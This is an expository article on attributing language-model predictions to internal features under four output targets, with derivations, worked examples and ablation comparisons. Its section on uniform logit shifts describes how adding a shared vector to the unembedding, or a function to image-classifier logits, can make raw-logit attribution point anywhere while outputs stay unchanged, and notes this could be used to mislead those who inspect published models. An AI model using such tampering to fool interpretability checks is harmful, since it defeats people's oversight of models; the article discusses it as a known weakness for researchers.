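# Attributing a language model's prediction to raw logits, demeaned logits, probabilities or log-probabilities

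## Logits, probabilities and the attribution of a prediction to features

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Attribution divides the credit for a prediction among units inside the model, showing, for example, how much one unit raised the score of "Paris" and how much another lowered it. To do this, a researcher must choose a single number to divide. It can be the token's raw score, its score relative to the average token, its probability, or the logarithm of its probability.

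These quantities have different derivatives, so the choice among them changes how much credit each feature gets, and people do not always notice which one they have chosen. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang complained that work on image classifiers routinely confused explanations of scores with explanations of probabilities. They blamed the confusion partly on software. PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the final step that converts scores to probabilities, so a method designed to explain a probability (their example is Integrated Gradients) explains a raw score when run on the unmodified model.

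### From the final state to a probability

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each add their output to a running vector. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) writes the vector after the last layer, the final state $x$, as the sum of the current token's starting embedding, the output of every attention block and the output of every MLP block. Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, while MLP blocks work on one position at a time.

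Two operations turn $x$ into scores. The final normalisation divides $x$ by its root mean square, $\rho$, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, $\gamma$. (Some models also subtract the mean of the coordinates or add a bias, which changes nothing important below.) The unembedding, a matrix with one vector $u_k$ per token $k$, then gives each token its logit:

$$z_k = \frac{u_k \cdot (\gamma \odot x)}{\rho}$$

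where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Ministral-3-8B, one of the models that He, Shen and colleagues examined in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), has a final state of 4,096 numbers and an unembedding with 131,072 rows, so each prediction comes with 131,072 logits.

A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax turns the whole list into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

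$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 (invented numbers, for illustration). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax gives the log-probability of a token $y$:

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The subtracted term depends on every token's logit, so an increase in another token's logit lowers the probability of $y$ even when $z_y$ stays the same.

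### A logit as a sum of contributions

A feature is an internal unit that adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the running state. It can be one of the model's neurons or a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and direction $d_s$, the final state is $x = \sum_s a_s d_s + r$, where $r$ is everything the features do not cover, including the embedding, bias terms and the autoencoder's errors.

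Now hold $\rho$ at the value it took on this prompt. Everything between $x$ and the logits is then linear, and the sum passes straight through:

$$z_k = \sum_s c(s,k) + b_k, \qquad c(s,k) = \frac{a_s \, u_k \cdot (\gamma \odot d_s)}{\rho}$$

Here $c(s,k)$ is the contribution of feature $s$ to the logit of token $k$, and the constant $b_k$ is the contribution of $r$, which varies by token but does not depend on the features. Each feature has a row of contributions, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the four targets differ only in how they use that row.

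Researchers call this method direct logit attribution, and they apply it to attention heads and whole layers as well as to features. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) contains the same formula with layer outputs in place of $a_s d_s$, and reports that the MLP blocks added to the target word's raw logit at every late layer. This doesn't show that those layers made the word more probable, because its probability also depends on what they added to the other words' logits.

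The decomposition adds up exactly, but it rests on some choices. Freezing $\rho$ is the most consequential. In reality a feature that changes $x$ also changes the length of $x$, and the normalisation divides that length out again. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution in video models, puts the objection sharply: a contribution that merely rescales the running state leaves the logit where it was, yet the frozen accounting gives it credit. If one lets $\rho$ vary, the derivative gives feature $s$

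$$c(s,k) - z_k \, \frac{a_s \, d_s \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

instead of $c(s,k)$. The correction is not small. Over the logits observed in *READ*, the part of the readout direction that the true gradient drops came to 32–44% of the whole.

The fractions $a_s \, d_s \cdot x / \lVert x \rVert^2$, taken over everything in $x$ including the remainder $r$, sum to one, so the corrected contributions sum to $z_k - z_k = 0$. They measure how sensitive the logit is to each part of the state, but no longer show how the parts make up its value. Freezing $\rho$ is the simplest way to get contributions that add up, but not the only one. *READ* lets the normalisation vary and averages the gradient along the path from the state before a block to the state after it. Each block then gets exactly the change in the logit that its own output causes, and these changes add up to the whole change from the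 first state to the last. The formulas for the four targets below need only derivatives, so they hold whether or not $\rho$ is frozen. With a varying $\rho$, the corrected contribution replaces $c(s,k)$ in each formula.

Another choice is to count only direct effects. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits into the unembedding applied to a component's own output and the unembedding applied to everything that later layers compute, partly from that output. The contribution $c(s,k)$ covers only the first part, so it leaves out any effect that an early feature has through later features. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which decomposes the margin between two labels this way, acknowledges that the method attributes a quantity to the last component that wrote it, whatever its original source. One way to trace the indirect effects is an attribution graph, which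 maps the direct linear effects of features on one another and on output tokens for one prompt.

Some models apply a nonlinear function after the unembedding. The Gemma-4 models pass each logit through $30\tanh(z/30)$, a soft cap that keeps it between −30 and 30, so He and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. A first-order analysis still works if each $c(s,k)$ is multiplied by the slope of the cap at token $k$, but the contributions then no longer sum to the capped logit.

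### The four targets and their derivatives

An output target is the number that an attribution is meant to explain. For a token $y$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the four targets are the raw logit $z_y$, the demeaned logit $z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_k z_k$, the log-probability $\log p_y$ and the probability $p_y$.

First-order attribution multiplies a feature's activation by the derivative of the target with respect to that activation. For any target $T$ computed from the logits, the chain rule gives

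$$A_T(s) = a_s \frac{\partial T}{\partial a_s} = \sum_k \frac{\partial T}{\partial z_k}\, c(s,k)$$

because $z_k$ changes with $a_s$ at the rate $c(s,k)/a_s$. All that remains is to find $\partial T/\partial z_k$ for each target.

For the raw logit the derivative is 1 at $k=y$ and 0 everywhere else, so the attribution is simply $c(s,y)$. Demeaning subtracts $1/V$ from the derivative at every token, which gives

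$$c(s,y) - \frac{1}{V}\sum_k c(s,k)$$

The log-probability needs the derivative of $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to $z_k$ yields $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$ again. So the derivative of $\log p_y$ is $1 - p_y$ at the target token and $-p_k$ at every other token, and the attribution is

$$c(s,y) - \sum_k p_k\, c(s,k)$$

For the probability, write $p_y = e^{\log p_y}$. Its derivative is $p_y$ times the derivative of the log-probability, which comes to $p_y(1-p_y)$ at the target and $-p_y p_k$ elsewhere. These are the usual derivatives of the softmax. The attribution is

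$$p_y\Big(c(s,y) - \sum_k p_k\, c(s,k)\Big)$$

All four attributions can be computed the same way, by taking what the feature adds to the target token's logit, subtracting some average of what it adds to the logits across the vocabulary, and multiplying the difference by an overall factor.

| Output target | Average subtracted from $c(s,y)$ | Overall factor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | none | 1 |
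| Demeaned logit | plain average, weight $1/V$ on each token | 1 |
| Log-probability | weighted average, weight $p_k$ on token $k$ | 1 |
| Probability | weighted average, weight $p_k$ on token $k$ | $p_y$ |

In the three-token illustration, suppose a feature adds 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three logits, and the target is the first token. The feature's attribution is 1 for the raw logit, 0.5 for the demeaned logit, 0.212 for the log-probability and 0.141 for the probability.

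With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the plain average gives each token a weight of less than eight millionths, so a strong rival counts no more than a token the model would never produce in that context. In the probability-weighted average, a rival with probability 0.4 gets 40% of the weight. Taking the plain average of $c(s,k)$ over the vocabulary is the same as computing the contribution with the average unembedding vector, so one can subtract that vector from every $u_k$ once and use the result on all prompts. The weighted average depends on the model's probabilities for each prompt, so one has to recompute it every time.

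Both averages include the target token itself. For the plain average this hardly matters, but for the weighted one it can matter a great deal, because a confident model puts most of the weight on $y$. Taking $y$ out of the sum and rescaling the other weights gives

$$c(s,y) - \sum_k p_k\, c(s,k) = (1-p_y)\Big(c(s,y) - \sum_{k\neq y} \frac{p_k}{1-p_y}\, c(s,k)\Big)$$

Wang and Wang call the bracket on the right the weighted contrast. They compare it with a mean contrast, which gives all the other classes the same weight, and a max contrast, which uses only the strongest other class. Their central proposition is that, for gradient methods, explaining the weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability, up to a factor of $p_y(1-p_y)$. This factor is the same for all features on a given prompt, but it shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty. Eriksson, Israelsson and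 Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, extend the proportionality to XGradCAM, which draws heatmaps over images.

He and colleagues use nearly the same template. They let a researcher choose any list of coefficients over the vocabulary and explain the weighted sum of logits. Their features are directions extracted from the unembedding rows, not units active inside the model, but the coefficients over tokens work the same way. A coefficient of 1 on $y$ and 0 elsewhere gives the raw logit, and subtracting $1/V$ from every coefficient gives the demeaned logit, which they call the vocabulary-mean contrast. The log-probability is not a fixed weighted sum of logits, but its derivative is a weighted sum of the logits' derivatives, with coefficients of $1-p_y$ on the target and $-p_k$ on the others.

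In this decomposition, every score includes an offset shared by all tokens, multiplied by the sum of the coefficients. The sum is 1 for the raw logit, so the offset remains, but it is 0 for the demeaned logit, probability and log-probability, which removes the offset.

### Logit difference and ablation

Researchers often already know which alternative token $r$ they want to compare with $y$. They can then use the logit difference, $z_y - z_r$, which subtracts the logit of $r$ instead of an average over the vocabulary. A feature's attribution is then $c(s,y) - c(s,r)$. The logit difference also equals $\log p_y - \log p_r$, since the log-sum term is the same for both tokens and cancels. Ferrando and colleagues use it to study why GPT-2 Small predicts "has" rather than "have" after a given subject, a question that involves only those two tokens.

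How hard a token's score is to explain depends on what it is compared with. He et al. rebuilt unembedding rows from their sparse features and checked whether the difference between the top token's score and a baseline kept the right sign. It did in all 1,505 evaluations when the baseline was the vocabulary mean, but in only 82.4% when the baseline was the second-ranked token. When two tokens have similar scores, a modest reconstruction error can reverse the sign of the difference.

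Derivatives predict what a small change would do. Ablation makes a large one: set the feature's activation to zero and measure how far the target falls. With $\rho$ and all other features fixed, this removes $c(s,k)$ from every logit at once. The raw logit, the demeaned logit and the logit difference are linear in the activation, so for them ablation and first-order attribution agree exactly. For the log-probability the drop is

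$$c(s,y) + \log \sum_k p_k\, e^{-c(s,k)}$$

When the contributions are small, the logarithm is close to $-\sum_k p_k\, c(s,k)$, which gives the first-order formula. Otherwise the drop in log-probability is larger than the formula predicts, by roughly half the probability-weighted variance of the feature's contributions across tokens. It is never smaller, because the exponential is convex. In the three-token illustration, ablation lowers the log-probability by 0.273, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.212, and the probability by 0.159, compared with an estimate of 0.141.

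When an experimenter zeroes a feature in an early layer of a running model, the later layers recompute and $\rho$ changes, so the measured drop combines the feature's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effects. A mismatch between an ablation and an attribution can therefore come from the curvature of the softmax or from computation that $c(s,k)$ leaves out, and the size of the mismatch isn't enough to tell which.

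## One prediction explained four ways

This example uses invented numbers, the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and a vocabulary of five tokens: "basketball", "football" and three words unrelated to sport. Four features act on the logits. Feature U adds 6 to all five. Feature C, which stands for "say a sport", adds 5 to both sports. Feature D ("Jordan, so basketball") adds 1 to "basketball" only, and feature S subtracts 1 from "football". Nothing else contributes to the logits and the normalisation stays fixed, so each logit is the sum of the four features' contributions to it.

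| | Basketball | Football | Each unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Logit** | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| **Probability** | 0.875 | 0.118 | 0.002 |

Real models have parts that behave like C and D. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) measures what each attention head in the open model Pythia-2.8b adds directly to the logits on prompts of this form. Some heads attend to the words "plays the sport of" and raise many sports at once, by about the same amounts whoever the athlete is. The MLP blocks at the last token have the same effect. Other heads attend to the athlete's name and raise the right sport, and they can do so even when the prompt is about something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still noticeably raises basketball. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues,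 2025) reports similar features in an 18-layer model that completes this section's prompt with "basketball" at 65% confidence. In that model, the basketball features also push football down, so a single feature may combine D and S.

### Scores for each target

For the raw logit, a feature's score is its entry in the basketball column: 6 for U, 5 for C, 1 for D and 0 for S. The scores add up to 12.

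For the demeaned logit, a feature's score is its contribution to basketball minus the average of its row. U adds 6 on average, so it scores $6-6=0$. C adds 10 in total over five tokens, an average of 2, so it scores $5-2=3$. D averages 0.2 and scores $1-0.2=0.8$. S averages −0.2 and scores $0-(-0.2)=0.2$. The five logits sum to 40, an average of 8, so the demeaned logit of basketball is $12-8=4$. The four scores also sum to $3+0.8+0.2+0=4$, because the average logit is the sum of the features' averages.

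The log-probability uses an average that weights each token by its probability. It is easier to see what this does after rearranging the formula from the previous section:

$$c(s,y) - \sum_k p_k\,c(s,k) = \sum_k p_k\,\big[c(s,y) - c(s,k)\big]$$

The bracket is how much further the feature moves basketball than it moves token $k$. C moves basketball and football equally, but moves basketball 5 further than each of the three unrelated words. Their combined probability is 0.00651, so C scores $5 \times 0.00651 = 0.033$. D moves basketball 1 further than every other token, so it scores their combined probability, 0.125. S moves basketball 1 further than football and the same distance as the unrelated words, so it scores football's probability, 0.118. U moves every token equally and scores 0.

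For the probability, one multiplies each log-probability score by 0.875. The order stays the same.

| Feature | Raw logit | Demeaned logit | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| S | 0 | 0.2 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| **Sum** | 12 | 4 | 0.276 | 0.241 |

The raw-logit and demeaned-logit attributions each sum to the quantity they explain, but the probability and log-probability attributions don't. Those sum to 0.241 and 0.276, while basketball's probability is 0.875 and its log-probability is −0.133. The two sums are rates of change, not shares of a total. If all four features grew by 1%, the log-probability would rise by about 0.00276.

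### Why the order changes

U has the highest score for the raw logit and a score of 0 for everything else. Adding 6 to every logit leaves all five probabilities where they were, so U did nothing to favour basketball over any other word. It gets credit in the first column only because that column measures basketball's logit from zero, and zero has no special meaning to a softmax. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason, though they find that it tends to work in practice. (Activation patching means running a model on one prompt while overwriting some of its activations with those from another prompt.)

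There are two ways to remove U. One is to look at the output of the softmax. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, examines probabilities as well as logits, on the grounds that probabilities separate a change specific to the answer from a change to the whole vocabulary. The other is to keep the logits and subtract something common to all of them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on the attribution method DeepLIFT, favours explaining the layer before the softmax and then normalises the contributions across classes. It justifies this by noting that subtracting the same value from every input to a softmax leaves the output unchanged, and the same reasoning applies to U.

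C has by far the highest demeaned score, 3, but falls behind both D and S for the log-probability. The two measures give different weight to the three unrelated words, which are the tokens that C separates from basketball. In the plain average, these words make up three fifths of the vocabulary, and C moves basketball 5 further than each of them, so it scores $5 \times \tfrac{3}{5} = 3$. In the weighted average, they count for only 0.65% of the total. Separating basketball from them barely raises its log-probability because they have almost no probability left to lose.

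S moves the other way. It lowers football's logit by 1 and leaves basketball's unchanged, so its raw score is 0. Its demeaned score is small because football is only one of five tokens. But football has 0.118 of the 0.125 probability that doesn't go to basketball, so lowering football's logit by 1 counts nearly as much in the log-probability score as raising basketball's by 1. S scores only 0.0065 below D. This gap is the combined probability of the unrelated words, because D raises basketball's logit relative to theirs and S does not.

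D and S have nearly equal scores, 0.125 and 0.118, which correctly reflects that each makes basketball more likely. But the scores don't show that one feature writes to basketball and the other to football. Heimersheim and Nanda list this among the drawbacks of log-probability, because a model can make an answer more likely by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of its strongest rivals, and these operations probably have different mechanisms.

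Demeaning loses a different distinction, between strong and weak rivals. Suppose another feature lowered an unrelated word's logit by 1, leaving the word with a probability of 0.002. The feature's demeaned score would be 0.2, the same as for S, while the log-probability would give 0.118 to S and 0.002 to the other feature. Whether this is a drawback depends on the purpose of the attribution. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* treats sensitivity to such demotions as an advantage of logits, because a component that pushes a token below the average visibly changes the token's logit, while its probability may be close to 0 both before and after.

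The small vocabulary exaggerates some of this. With five tokens, subtracting the plain average lowers C's score by 2. If the same features acted on the same two sports in a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, it would lower C's score by less than 0.0001. C would stay at almost exactly 5 and D at almost exactly 1, while S would fall to about 0.000008. Only U's score would be the same as it is here. In a vocabulary of realistic size, demeaning mostly removes whatever a feature adds to nearly every token. For a feature like D, which acts on a handful of tokens, the demeaned logit is almost equal to the raw logit.

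### Removing each feature

Ablation reproduces the scores above for the raw and demeaned logits. For example, removing C lowers the demeaned logit of basketball by 3, from 4 to 1. The log-probability requires recomputing the softmax after each ablation.

| Feature removed | Logits: basketball, football, others | Probability of basketball | Fall in log-probability | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
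| C | 7, 5, 6 | 0.447 | 0.673 | 0.033 |
| D | 11, 10, 6 | 0.720 | 0.194 | 0.125 |
| S | 12, 11, 6 | 0.727 | 0.185 | 0.118 |
| U | 6, 4, 0 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C now has the largest effect, more than three times that of removing D and about twenty times what C's first-order score predicts. The first-order scores for D and S are also too low, but only by a factor of about 1.6. C also has the largest effect on the probability, which falls by 0.428 without C, 0.155 without D and 0.148 without S.

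To see where C's effect went, reduce it one unit at a time instead of removing it at once.

| C's contribution to each sport | Probability of basketball | Combined probability of the unrelated words | Fall in log-probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.875 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.116 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.263 | 0.299 |
| 0 | 0.447 | 0.493 | 0.673 |

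Removing the first unit of C causes a drop of 0.011, and removing the last causes a drop of 0.373. At full strength, C keeps the three unrelated words so improbable that a slightly weaker C would suppress them almost as well. Removing C entirely raises their combined probability to nearly half, with each at 0.164 and football at 0.060. The derivative ranks C third because it measures only the effect of slightly weakening C, which is small because C's effect is saturated.

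If C added only 2.5 to each sport, its first-order score would be 0.185, more than five times the score it gets for adding 5. A researcher who compared the two cases by gradient alone would conclude that the weaker feature was more important.

The gradient can also overestimate C's effect. If we start from the model without C and use the derivative there to predict the effect of adding it, the unrelated words have a combined probability of 0.493, so the estimate is $5 \times 0.493 = 2.46$. The true gain is still 0.673. Overestimates also occur in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of patching connections inside a model and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large as the real effects. For the most extreme connection, the measured quantity followed a concave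 curve along the path to the altered input, so its slope at the start exaggerated the total change.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give an example that looks more like C. They overwrote the activations of attention heads with values from altered prompts, measured how the log-probability of the correct token changed, and compared that change with the gradient's prediction. One of their tasks uses sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2, one head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the gradient's estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

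Zhang and Wang correct for this by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which captures how the slope changes. For C, this term is the half-variance correction from the previous section. It equals 0.081 and raises the estimate from 0.033 to 0.113, still far short of 0.673. They also propose splitting the change into several steps and recomputing both terms at each one. Five steps bring the estimate for C to 0.632.

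The same calculation can also show which estimates may be unreliable, without any ablation. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and flag a component when the ratio exceeds 0.3. The GPT-2 head had a ratio of 1.32. In the example, D and S both have a ratio of 0.44 and C has a ratio of 2.5, so all three are worth checking, especially C. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

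The comparison is limited because all the curvature in this example comes from the softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error they measured to the nonlinear response of the network after the patched component. Their example shows that gradients can badly misrank a component when the target is a log-probability, but it does not show that the softmax is the cause.

Ablation has a weakness too, since its effects don't sum to the total. Basketball would have a probability of 0.2 if all the logits were equal, and the features together raise its log-probability by 1.476 from that baseline. The four falls in the ablation table sum to only 1.052. Removing D and S together lowers the log-probability by 0.570, but removing each separately lowers it by a total of only 0.379, because either feature alone still keeps football's probability down. The demeaned scores have no such interactions.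 Removing C always lowers basketball's score by 3, D by 0.8 and S by 0.2, regardless of which other features have been removed.

### Basketball rather than football

Unlike the four targets, the logit difference between the two sports singles out football. Its attributions are 0 for U, 0 for C, 1 for D and 1 for S, which add up to the difference between the two logits, 12 − 10 = 2.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this gap is also the log-odds between the two tokens. The odds are therefore $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1 in favour of basketball. D and S each multiply the odds by 2.7, while C and U don't change them. Without C, the model would give basketball a much lower probability, but the odds of basketball over football would still be 7.4 to 1.

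Wang and Wang distinguish the question "why this class?" from "why this class, but not others?". The raw logit fits the first question. Demeaned logits, probabilities and log-probabilities all fit versions of the second, but they give different attributions because "others" is defined differently for each.

| Quantity | Question | Features in order of score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | What made up basketball's score of 12? | U, C, D, S |
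| Demeaned logit | What put basketball 4 above the average token? | C, D, S, U |
| Log-probability, first-order | Which feature, if it grew by 1%, would raise basketball's probability by the largest factor? | D, S, C, U |
| Probability, first-order | Which feature, if it grew by 1%, would add the most percentage points? | D, S, C, U |
| Log-probability, ablation | Without which feature would basketball's probability fall by the largest factor? | C, D, S, U |
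| Logit difference | Why basketball rather than football? | D and S tied, then C and U at 0 |

The answer to the last question depends on the rival word. If the rival is an unrelated word instead of football, C scores 5, D scores 1, and S and U score 0. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show the same dependence for words in the prompt rather than internal features. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The important word in explaining why it predicted "barking" rather than "crying" was "dog", but for "barking" rather than "walking" it was "stop". Explanations of "barking" alone usually attributed the prediction mostly to the last word, "from", which accounts for the "-ing" but not for the choice of verb.

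Even against a single chosen rival, a logit difference can rise because the answer's logit rose or because the rival's fell, which is why D and S tie at 1. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also looking at the individual logits, which distinguish the two in this example because D changes basketball's logit and S changes football's. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than other metrics when the metrics disagree, partly because it leaves out components that raise both candidates.

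Chughtai and colleagues consider that omission a drawback. Earlier work on the "John and Mary" sentences used the difference between the two names' logits, so it explained how the model picks the right name but not how it comes to predict a name at all. They consider the narrower question valid, provided that researchers are explicit about what it leaves unexplained. In the basketball example, it leaves out the role of C. A score of 0 for C is correct if the choice is already between two sports, but the model also has to narrow five tokens to two, and C is the only feature that raises both sports above the unrelated words.

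## Uniform logit shifts: same predictions, different explanations

In the basketball example, feature U added 6 to every logit, so it had the highest raw-logit score but no effect on the prediction. More generally, uniform shifts can give almost any feature almost any raw-logit score without changing any probability.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

Add the same amount $t$ to every logit. The new probability of token $k$ is

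$$p'_k = \frac{e^{z_k+t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+t}} = \frac{e^t\, e^{z_k}}{e^t \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

The proof requires $t$ to be the same for every token, but $t$ can be any function of the input. If $t$ is a constant, its derivative is zero and first-order attributions don't change. If $t$ depends on a feature's activation $a_s$, the derivative of every logit with respect to $a_s$ changes by $\partial t/\partial a_s$, and the feature's raw-logit attribution changes by $a_s\,\partial t/\partial a_s$.

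The converse also holds. If two sets of logits $z$ and $z'$ give the same probabilities, they give the same log-probabilities, and therefore

$$z'_k - z_k = \log \sum_j e^{z'_j} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $k$, so the two sets of logits differ by a uniform shift. The probabilities determine every difference between logits but not the shift, which is one number per prompt.

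### Adding one vector to every row of the unembedding

In a language model, it is easy to build a shift that depends on the input. Take any vector $v$ and add it to every token's unembedding vector, so that $u_k$ becomes $u_k + v$. Every logit then changes by

$$t = \frac{v \cdot (\gamma \odot x)}{\rho}$$

which varies from prompt to prompt with the final state $x$ but is the same for all tokens. The contribution of feature $s$ to every logit changes by

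$$\delta_s = \frac{a_s\, v \cdot (\gamma \odot d_s)}{\rho}$$

This is $a_s/\rho$ times the dot product of $v$ with the feature's direction after the normalisation gain is applied. Nothing before the unembedding changes, so the activations, the directions and $\rho$ stay the same.

The choice of $v$ determines which features gain and which lose. If the directions $\gamma \odot d_s$ of the active features are linearly independent, then for any list of changes $\delta_s$, and so any list of raw scores for a given token, some $v$ produces it. Even without independence, some $v$ will put a chosen feature first unless its scaled direction $a_s(\gamma \odot d_s)$ is a weighted average of the other features' scaled directions. In that case its score is always the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't exceed all of them.

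In the basketball example, feature S lowered football's logit by 1 and did not change basketball's. We can choose a $v$ that adds 7 to S's contribution to every token's logit and does not change the other features' contributions (these numbers are again invented).

| | Original unembedding | With $v$ added |
|---|---|---|
| S's contributions: basketball, football, others | 0, −1, 0 | 7, 6, 7 |
| Logits: basketball, football, others | 12, 10, 6 | 19, 17, 13 |
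| Probability of basketball | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| S's score, raw logit | 0 | 7 |
| S's score, demeaned logit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| S's score, log-probability | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| S's score, probability | 0.104 | 0.104 |

S had the lowest raw score of the four and now has the highest, ahead of U (6) and C (5). The two models still give the same probabilities on every prompt.

The scores for the other three targets don't change because each subtracts an average of the feature's contributions. When every contribution rises by $\delta_s$, an average whose weights sum to one also rises by $\delta_s$, so the difference stays the same. The weights $p_k$ and the factor $p_y$ are probabilities, so they don't change either. A logit difference is also unchanged, because $\delta_s$ cancels between its two tokens. Raw-logit scores still change if $\rho$ is allowed to vary. This alters the size of the shift in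 each feature's score, but the shift is still the same for every token and still depends on $v$.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that this freedom is essentially the only one at the last layer. Suppose two models each apply a linear map and a softmax to their final states and assign the same probabilities on every input. If the states and output vectors vary enough to span the space, the models differ only by an invertible change of coordinates and one vector added to all the output vectors. The change of coordinates doesn't affect raw attributions if one transforms the feature directions along with the states, because every dot product keeps its value. The two models' raw attributions can then differ only because of the added vector.

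Lee and Kondor also checked the symmetry numerically. They drew a random output matrix for 10 classes and 1,000 random states of 32 numbers each, then rewrote the pair in 100 equivalent ways, each with its own change of coordinates and shared vector. The largest difference in any probability was $3.43 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. This checks the algebra but involves no trained model. In a real model, the equality also depends on numerical precision. Between 128 and 256, for instance, the 16-bit bfloat16 format can represent only whole numbers, so a shift that pushed the logits into that range would erase smaller differences between tokens.

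The construction requires the softmax to come directly after the unembedding. The Gemma-4 models apply a soft cap to each logit before the softmax, so adding $v$ moves large logits less than small ones and changes the probabilities.

### Altered image classifiers

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) described this problem for image classifiers before anyone had built attribution graphs for language models. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* considers saliency maps, which score each pixel by the gradient of a class's logit with respect to that pixel. They observed that adding the same arbitrary function $g$ of the image to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of $g$, so the saliency map can take any form. The loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class, stays the same, and so do its gradients. They concluded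 that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

They also showed that adding a sine wave of tiny amplitude and very high frequency to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. So switching to log-probabilities doesn't make gradients trustworthy in general. The sine wave is a weaker objection than the shared vector $v$, though, because it slightly alters the model's outputs and relies on a very jagged function. Adding $v$ doesn't change the outputs at all, and is as smooth as the model's own unembedding.

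Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out such an alteration on a real network. They took VGG19, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and looked at its last pooling layer, a grid of positions with many channels at each. They summed the activations of all channels at the top-left position, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit:

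$$t = 10 \sum_k A_{00k}$$

where $A_{00k}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at that position. The alteration took no training and no change to the images, and the altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for any picture.

They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which shows which regions of a picture raised a chosen score. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of that score and adds up the weighted channels. For each picture they compared four heatmaps, one for each combination of network (original or altered) and score (logit or probability).

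| Class to locate | Logit, altered network | The other three heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer ball | upper-left corner | the ball |
| Maze | upper-left corner | lines drawn on the grass |
| Dog | upper-left corner | the dog |

Altering the network did not change the heatmaps based on probabilities, but it moved those based on logits to the same corner, regardless of the picture or the class being explained. Lerma and Lucas distinguish this from a known failure in which a classifier recognises horses by a watermark that happens to appear in horse photographs. A heatmap that highlights the watermark is correct, because the watermark does determine that classifier's output. In the altered VGG19, the corner has no more influence on the output than it had before.

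Three pictures are enough here because the algebra guarantees that the probability heatmaps can't change. The experiment also shows that a simple, fixed alteration can outweigh the rest of the logit gradient. Lerma and Lucas compared only logits and probabilities, but subtracting the mean logit would also have kept the heatmaps unchanged, since $t$ is added to every logit and therefore cancels when the mean is subtracted.

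They suggest that someone with access to a model repository could use such an alteration to undermine confidence in a model, and that it would be hard to notice because all the outputs stay the same. Someone could use the shared vector in the same way on a language model with published weights. Anyone who then checked the model with raw-logit attribution would see whichever features the vector favoured.

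### Does the problem arise in ordinary training?

One could reply that nobody has tampered with most models. A trained network has one unembedding, so its raw attributions are the same every time they are computed, and the component shared by all logits may be small or at least stable.

Srinivas and Fleuret took a version of this reply seriously and asked why the saliency maps of ordinary classifiers look so sensible if logit gradients can be arbitrary. Their hypothesis treats a class's logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of that class. The gradient of the "dog" logit then shows how to change an image so that it looks more like a typical dog picture. A uniform shift changes this density but not the classifier's predictions, so a network's logit gradients could look sensible because training happened to give it a reasonable density, rather than because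 they explain its classifications.

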